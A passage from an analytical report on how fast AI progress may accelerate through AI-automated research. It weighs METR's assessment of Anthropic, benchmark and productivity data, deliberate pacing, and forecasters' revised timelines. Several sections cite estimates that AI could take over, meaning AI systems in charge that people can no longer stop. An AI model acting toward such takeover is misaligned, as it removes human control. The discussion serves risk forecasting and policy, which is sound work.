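| Gradual | 30% | 37% | 23% |
| Medium-speed | 45% | 47.5% | 44% |
| Very fast | 25% | 65% | 33% |

The probability of a very fast takeoff now rises from 25% to 33%, instead of 47%. In this example, finding out whether there was a new training method matters more than measuring the acceleration more precisely.

It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If the company then announces that AI writes 95% of its code, the probabilities should hardly change, since every regime predicts that. A jump in revenue might also add little if customers are paying more for the same model improvements that have already been counted.

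### Other causes of an apparent acceleration

New training methods have already caused at least one apparent acceleration. Epoch AI's index started rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length, and well before AI agents could do much research.

A new training method can speed up progress even if total compute grows no faster than before. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a company's training compute. The company can increase that amount almost a hundredfold just by moving chips from other stages of training. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. Progress might be unusually fast for a year or two and then slow down, without any feedback loop. If progress accelerates while total compute grows steadily, the cause could therefore be a shift of compute to a new method.

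How an index is built can also affect the result. In the method behind Epoch's index, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. If that benchmark covers coding, and coding is improving fastest, the split makes the index rise faster. The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose progress normally averages 15 points a year, happens to be 10 in the baseline period and then reaches 18. It looks 1.8 times as fast as before but is only 1.2 times the normal rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR raised this concern about its own estimate for Anthropic, and was also concerned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

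Outsiders can miss an acceleration that shows up only in unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models make this explanation untenable.

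But adding internal models can also create a false appearance of acceleration. Suppose a chart dates older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of their training, three months before release. A year of ordinary progress then appears to take nine months, so progress looks a third faster. Researchers can avoid this by dating every model the same way.

### Deliberate slowing

Companies might also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

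It is hard to know how much difference this has made. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* found that none of the companies had named a model it would delay. Anthropic had paused some higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. People also disagree about what pacing would involve. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when companies develop AI above a certain level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing how fast to develop AI, and says nobody knows how to do this in practice.

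If companies do choose to slow down, their slower progress could be mistaken for diminishing returns. Suppose capability rises by 20 points one year and 12 the next. Ideas may have become harder to find, or the company may have moved half of its researchers to safety work. If research effort kept growing while progress slowed, returns have probably fallen. But if the company cut its effort, the slowdown is little evidence about returns, and progress could speed up again as soon as the company reversed that decision.

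A limit based on capability would instead cause models from several companies to cluster just below it, as though the technology had reached a ceiling. A limit based on one measure would also encourage companies to improve in ways that the measure misses. In November, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had published its progress on pretraining perplexity, which is closely related to pretraining loss, and proposed it as a basis for pacing. Both measures leave out reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

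A deliberate slowdown can change which regime a takeoff belongs to. If software could take AI from human level to far beyond it in eight months, but companies paused for six months in the middle, the takeoff would last 14 months and count as medium-speed. Concluding from this that self-improvement was weak would be a dangerous mistake. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If the limit worked, we might never observe a very fast takeoff, even if one was technically possible.

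### Signals that come too late

Several of the clearest signals would leave little time to act on them. If a very fast takeoff lasts eight months, an acceleration might take three months to show up in the index, and outsiders might see the results another three months later. Governments would then have two months to agree on a response and carry it out.

Full automation of AI research is also a poor trigger for government action, because most of the acceleration might happen before then. METR's May review criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI but has not reached full recursive self-improvement.

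A widening lead over competitors is another late signal, because outsiders can't measure it until the followers release their models. Economic growth is later still. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that counts of errors AI has introduced into a company's research also come late, since somebody has to find the errors first. It adds that Anthropic publishes measures of AI's role in its research without saying what values would trigger limits. Without such values, people could argue for months about whether even an early signal was serious.

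Most of the signals that come early enough to act on are inside AI companies. They include tests of whether AI can choose good experiments, the share of chips used to run AI systems doing research, and how much progress a team makes when it gets more AI labour but no more chips. These are weaker evidence than a series of shrinking doubling times. Governments could respond with steps that are easy to reverse, such as requiring companies to report more often or let in outside inspectors, and decide in advance what further evidence would justify a pause.

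## What measurements of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 show

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers used Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures for training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 people, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

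The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project think that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about messier work.

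Faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but METR is confident that its use wasn't growing any faster than before. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, METR thought a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help.

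The timing fits this explanation, since Claude became able to write code unaided for hours around the time the scores began to climb faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. One employee described giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, algorithmic ideas, or chips for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident, because its view changed several times as more information came in. Twelve months is also too short a period to rule out a slower takeoff, since a bottleneck that appeared in 2028 could still stretch a takeoff from months to years.

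Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. NDTV adds that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings, and that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of AI companies' models.

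Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group*, 2026). Publishing the causes would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence of the redactions, but it gives no further reason to believe the 80% figure.

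Anthropic had planned to have much stronger security and monitoring by the time it reached a threshold of two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, the company estimated its speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

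### Doubts about the doubling

Ord thinks the test scores may show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump. If a company's models normally gain 10 points a year and one unusually large run adds another 5, scores rise by 15 points that year, and the trend looks 1.5 times as steep even though the underlying pace hasn't changed.

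Ord's figure is below METR's confidence interval, which allows for noise in the scores but not for a different way of treating Mythos. However, METR also tried other statistical methods, used other sets of benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave a pace of about double. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also points out that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. This is a good reply to Ord only if you trust METR.

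Anthropic's acceleration may also reflect catching up with other companies. It looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR accepts that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of explosions appeared earlier, tested METR's result against public data, expecting to undermine it, but was convinced by it.

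According to Naam, the economists Garicano and Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This finding and METR's may partly describe the same thing, despite their apparent contradiction. METR ruled out only a faster rise in training compute, and companies also spend heavily on running agents. METR counts a week of research by an agent as AI's contribution, while an economist counts it as a cost.

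METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to rise again just before the study ended, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. In mathematics, for example, AI's test scores haven't started rising much faster, even as AI has solved problems that had been open for decades.

### An earlier acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration across the industry. It used four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

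Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to only the early data for each measure. It checked how well each curve predicted the scores of models released over the following six months, then added another model to the early data and repeated the process. This is a better test than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can match random variation in past scores and still predict badly.

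Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up since 2023. Two straight lines fit the data for these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions. However, it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

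The acceleration on Epoch's index began in 2024, too early for AI's help with research to explain it. METR's baseline period for Anthropic started at about the same time, so the doubling that METR found would mostly be in addition to this earlier acceleration, unless Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning models late.

Epoch couldn't determine the shape of the growth from the data so far, because several other accelerating curves predicted the individual measures about as well as the two straight lines did. If the two lines are right, AI got a single boost from a new way of training, but if a hyperbola is right, progress will keep speeding up.

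One of the four measures, METR's 50% horizon, had also become very noisy by then. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5, released the previous August, had a horizon of three hours. If we take GPT-5's figure as exact, the horizon doubled every three months by the central estimate, every eight months by the bottom of the interval and every six weeks by the top. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5, it had doubled about every five months, so the Claude Opus 4.6 result was compatible with both a slowdown and an almost fourfold acceleration.

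### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's November report is useful because it covers real research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also broke the results down by kind of work. The table adds two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the report.

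| Research task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI suspects that researchers have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, which could bias the rise in success rates in either direction. If researchers learned what agents were good at and gave them more of it, success rates would rise even without any improvement in the models. But success rates would understate the improvement if researchers grew bolder and handed over harder work.

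In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers are also running more experiments, with the number per active experimenter reaching a record in August. But researchers had gained computing power as well as better agents, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from each.

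OpenAI's models don't show anything like a doubling, however. On the company's version of Epoch's index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14. The company's figure is only 17% higher, and part of the difference could come from using different versions of the index. An average over 15 months can also hide a recent change. If models had gained 14 points a year for the first 12 months and 26 points a year for the last three, the average would still be 16.4.

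In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if each advance takes more research than the last. The company would then need ever more research effort to keep its old pace, and AI could be supplying much of that effort.

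### From more code to faster progress

Progress is hard to measure, and the usual ways of inferring it from the amount of code written are unreliable. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Newer tools are much better, but METR later found that it couldn't run such a trial because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. It instead used a survey, a less trustworthy method, in which engineers and researchers reported that AI roughly doubled their output.

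Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. "Merged" means added to the company's shared code. Anthropic itself says that eightfold almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out the real gain. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and their code output rises by a factor M while AI doesn't help with anything else, a standard economic model gives

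researcher's output = M^β

Kwa assumes β is one half, so an eightfold increase in code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This model assumes that extra code is a moderately good substitute for other work, such as thinking and running experiments, but the result hardly depends on that assumption. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less of their time coding and have far more time for everything else. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on it, and a fourfold gain per hour would be enough. Kwa gets a total gain of between 2.7 and 3.1 in both cases.

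The wordiness of the code matters more. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, but that estimate comes from only ten people.

Kwa converts researchers' output into a company's overall pace using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which pace is proportional to output raised to the power of 0.55. The right-hand column below shows the figures after adjusting for wordier code and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code.

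| Increase since before AI | Taking the code at face value | Allowing for wordier code |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Each researcher's output | 2.8-fold | 1.8- to 2.1-fold |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.8-fold | 1.4- to 1.5-fold |

These figures for the overall pace come from different evidence than METR's later assessment, and they fall between Ord's 1.4 and METR's 2. Kwa's own central estimate for researchers' output is 2.5, which implies a pace of about 1.7. The calculation is a first attempt, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The estimate may also be too low, since AI now helps with more than code. But *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Mythos was announced, put the speed-up of research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at only about 1.6.

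Estimates from staff surveys are far higher. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 3.5-fold productivity gain is enough to double the pace of progress, and a 12-fold gain would make the company's progress almost four times as fast, well above the top of METR's range. People may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps them most, or counting work they would never have done without it. Such surveys are better evidence that AI's help is growing than of how large it is.

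### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data, he finds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in AI's favour for vague instructions and faulty tools. Predictions based on scores from the capabilities index were roughly six hours for Google, which was 41 times too long, and nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too long. The original AI 2027 scenario was out by a factor of more than 100.

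Part of the explanation is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR itself acknowledges. A computer has to be able to mark every answer, which leaves little room for judgement. The AI works alone and is rarely penalised much for mistakes or wasted resources. Witkin also criticises METR for measuring how long the tasks take humans using a small and unrepresentative group.

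Much of the gap may come from how people measure human time. METR's times are for skilled programmers who don't know the project, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, an OpenAI researcher would finish a benchmark task rated at nine hours in 54 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Naam accepts that some such gap was expected and that METR and the AI 2027 team both warned about it.

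If horizons double every five months, a constant 33-fold gap would put real work only about two years behind the benchmarks, because 33-fold is about five doublings. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

This depends heavily on the choice of 80%. We can put OpenAI's success rates into the time-horizon formula from the beginning of the report, treating the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

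| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 50% horizon's doubling time was about five months, close to the benchmark's rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These numbers are rough, since they come from two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the data, but the 80% result agrees with Naam's. The horizons probably grew at different rates because many of the remaining failures have little to do with a task's length. An agent that misunderstands one request in five will fail a fifth of its ten-minute tasks, however good it becomes at long ones.

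Which time horizon matters depends on how people use AI. A researcher who checks everything can gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, if checking is quick. AI mostly helps this way at Anthropic, so horizons of a few minutes at 80% reliability are compatible with a doubled pace. Fully automating research requires much greater reliability. Naam's evidence is more relevant to that goal and suggests it is further away than the benchmarks imply, though a method that taught models to notice their own misunderstandings could change that quickly.

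### Which regimes the results favour

| Result | Regimes it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI (METR) | Medium-speed and very fast over gradual | Moderate |
| Three of four measures accelerated from about 2024 (Epoch AI) | None in particular | Very weak |
| Agents' success on research tasks has doubled (OpenAI) | None in particular | Very weak |
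| Index gains only slightly above trend (OpenAI) | Gradual and medium-speed over very fast | Weak |
| No significant speed-up by October (Google DeepMind) | Gradual and medium-speed over very fast | Weak |
| More code implies a pace 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast (Kwa) | Medium-speed and very fast over gradual | Weak |
| 80% horizons of minutes on real tasks (Naam) | Gradual and medium-speed over very fast | Weak to moderate |

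METR's result closely resembles the earlier worked example, in which a company's models improved twice as fast while its training compute grew at the old rate. With that example's invented numbers, the probability of a very fast takeoff rose from 25% to 47%, or to 33% if a new training method might have been responsible. METR's work on causes makes it less likely that a new method is the main explanation, so the higher figure is more appropriate for readers who trust the redacted evidence, and something nearer the lower figure for those who don't. If METR is right, the feedback loop is also stronger than Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, a range that would eventually raise the pace by at most a quarter.

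The weak results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best reason to be cautious about METR's results. Researchers at all three companies use AI heavily, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, we would expect a larger effect at the other two. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, or its rivals' acceleration was too recent to show up in their averages. Or perhaps much of what METR measured was Anthropic catching up, in which case its pace should slow now that it has caught up.

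Telling a medium-speed takeoff from a very fast one with these data is even harder, because all three companies were adding chips throughout, and Anthropic and OpenAI were also spending far more on agents.

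## What forecasters expect and why they changed their minds

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Most of them forecast when some milestone will arrive rather than how long a takeoff will last, so readers have to infer which takeoff speed they expect.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* gave the revised date for superintelligence as 2034.

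The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved the dates only slightly. One of its methods extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20 before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He also guessed that the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Extrapolating from revenue and from METR's time horizons gave similar dates.

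Three months later, Lifland had moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of AI research, from about 2030 to 2027, according to TheZvi. Everyone on the team now thinks this will probably happen in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The METR report influenced them more than any other source. If it is right, AI's help with research is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in August the team had judged progress to be at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance.

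These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They also imply that the forecasters take a very fast takeoff seriously. If the superhuman researcher arrives during 2027, and AI that can do all white-collar work has about an even chance of arriving by the end of that year, the gap between the two could easily be only months.

The August changes to the forecasting model pointed towards a somewhat slower takeoff, because the team had previously left out the time it takes to train a new AI model with each improvement. But Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thought takeoffs of more than five years would be quite unlikely once the forecasting model allowed for AI speeding up hardware research. He measured takeoff from automated coding, an earlier starting point than this report uses, to AI that can do all white-collar work.

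### Christiano changes the date

Christiano's warnings attracted attention because he had been the best-known advocate of slow takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Christiano meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of controlling it. In 2023 he had put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

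Christiano (2026) discussed a different event, a takeover, in which AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of three lectures, he said there was a "high risk" of this within three years. He thought the odds of a takeover would be about even if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way, though he called any number for this a subjective opinion. Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was speaking for himself.

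He says the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was about speed. AI's results in mathematics and computer science, along with the METR report, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning is a lot like mathematics, so it could see a similar surge. Machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but AI companies are putting far more effort into automating it.

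Christiano seems to have changed his mind very little about how takeoff would happen. He had long expected AI to take over more and more research, with each advance speeding up the next. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his view was perhaps less extreme than that of Carl Shulman, who expected something like a thousand years of intellectual progress in a month. His view still allowed for very rapid change. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano could have described much the same future in 2016, but with later dates.

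However, the new dates undermine Christiano's earlier forecast about the economy. In 2021 he thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He now puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer 10% than 1%, or well above 10% if companies go at full speed. Such a takeover would almost certainly come before a year of 10% growth, so people could no longer count on economic growth as a warning. Takeoff could still pass his old test for "slow" if a superintelligence needed several years to build the factories and robots that would let output double in a year.

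### Cotra and others who moved

Cotra's earlier model, Biological Anchors, also pointed to much later dates. It estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. According to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the model originally forecast such AI for about 2050, and an update moved the date to about 2040.

Cotra now works at METR, where colleagues carried out the Anthropic investigation. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra thought after reading their report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. This is a weaker claim than Christiano's forecast because it gives no probability and covers only what some of the evidence would imply if taken at face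 value. Well before the report, in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra discussed AI companies' plans to use AI for safety work while it was rapidly improving itself.

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says he now considers the METR report a reason to think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year.

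### Forecasters who expect something slower

Naam and the economists Garicano and Imas doubt that an intelligence explosion is close. Their arguments still leave room for a medium-speed takeoff.

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is closer to the gradual view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a claim about impact takeoff, and capability takeoff could still be fast. He also takes recursive self-improvement seriously, and says his framework of AI as a "normal technology" applies unless something like it causes a break.

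Ord had argued in July for "broad timelines", which spread probability over a wide range of dates. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still found an intelligence explosion credible.

### The expert panel

The latest dates come from an April and May survey of a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

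The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If we include it, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and the date by which AGI is more likely than not moves to the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians come from separate questions.)

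The panel's milestone is stricter than the AI Futures Project's in some ways, since an unreleased model wouldn't count and most of the panel would have to be convinced. It is easier in another, because the AI doesn't have to match the very best experts. These differences might explain a gap of a few years, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years. Like any timeline, the panel's dates don't show how fast takeoff would be.

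The panel has been too cautious about software and mathematics. Its median expert expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR put Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. The panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reported a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 6% a year, and AI met that condition in the second year. The 2050 forecast could still be right, because AI could master mathematics long before it could do every office job.

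### Comparing the events

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | AI that can do the whole job of AI research better than people | Median of 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project authors | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can do the whole job of AI research better than people | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
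| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Median expert on the panel | Most of the panel agrees that commercial AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Some of these forecasts are closer than they look. Christiano's one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year is compatible with it most likely taking much longer. Lifland's median, which marks a 50% chance, is also close to Mowshowitz's "under 50%", although Mowshowitz's figure sounds more like a doubt than a prediction.

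None of these forecasts gives the length of a takeoff directly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. This question is more useful because it separates speed from date, so people who think AI won't reach that level by 2027 can still answer it.

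### Does the distinction matter?

Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion deserves so much debate. If one is possible, he thinks it will happen. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't think anyone could achieve one. Even without an explosion, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. In three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that mathematicians couldn't, and people don't count that as an explosion.

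Smith is right that both paths lead to superhuman AI, which means much of the preparation is the same. But his argument about slowing down covers only the years before an intelligence explosion. Halving the speed of an eight-month takeoff would give people another eight months to study systems that were already close to dangerous. Two to five extra years beforehand also seem more valuable than he suggests, since companies could use them to improve security and governments to pass laws.

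His point about the economy is stronger. Technologies often spread quickly once they are useful enough to adopt, so steady progress in AI could still cause sudden changes in one industry after another. Workers in those industries might not be able to tell which kind of takeoff was happening.

### What they still disagree about

Researchers still disagree about the returns to research. Forethought found that they are probably high enough for progress to accelerate, while Garicano and Imas lean the other way. Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at, because answers are easy to check and many easy discoveries remain for a tireless researcher. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, by thinking ten times as fast and never stopping. The comparison with mathematics may fail because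 an AI researcher may need 50 times as many chips to test 50 times as many ideas, whereas a mathematician can try more proofs just by working more hours.

Physical experiments matter more when AI moves from AI research to other kinds of work, because a company can test a training method on its own chips but not a drug or a new factory process. Lifland guesses that accounting for data shortages would lengthen his timelines "a bit", while Reed, the former GovAI researcher, thinks such shortages could add years to a takeoff. Cotra's expectation that AI would develop new weapons very quickly after a feedback loop also depends on how much AI could learn without slow physical tests.

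Forecasters also disagree about what benchmark scores mean in practice. The AI Futures Project accepts part of Naam's criticism of benchmarks. It now prefers coding uplift to time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation. But uplift is hard to measure too. The evidence Kokotajlo considered ranged from a METR study that put uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, to an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 lengthens his 21-month forecast to 33 months. The change is fairly small given how much estimates of current uplift differ, because his method assumes that uplift will keep growing exponentially, which is the kind of extrapolation Naam objects to most.

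### How independent are the forecasts?

Many forecasters who changed their estimates in November were reacting to the same METR report. Suppose the report triples the odds of a very fast takeoff. Someone who gave it a 25% probability should move to 50%. If that person then hears that five experts changed their minds because of the report, and triples the odds again for each of them, the probability rises above 99% without any new evidence about AI.

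The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's views. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an earlier article that called Anthropic's prediction unlikely, thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Shlegeris and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments or discussion. Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that one of the METR report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. It also reports that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees. These connections make the forecasters' agreement weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers, though they don't mean the forecasters are wrong.

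Still, their changes of mind are some evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) argues that one person's change can be more informative than a change in a survey average, which may move only because different people answered. Greenblatt and METR's own team had both expected much less acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming their own views. Mowshowitz is less impressed, because he thinks the report mostly confirmed what AI companies' staff had been saying for months, and that anyone it surprised should have changed their mind earlier.

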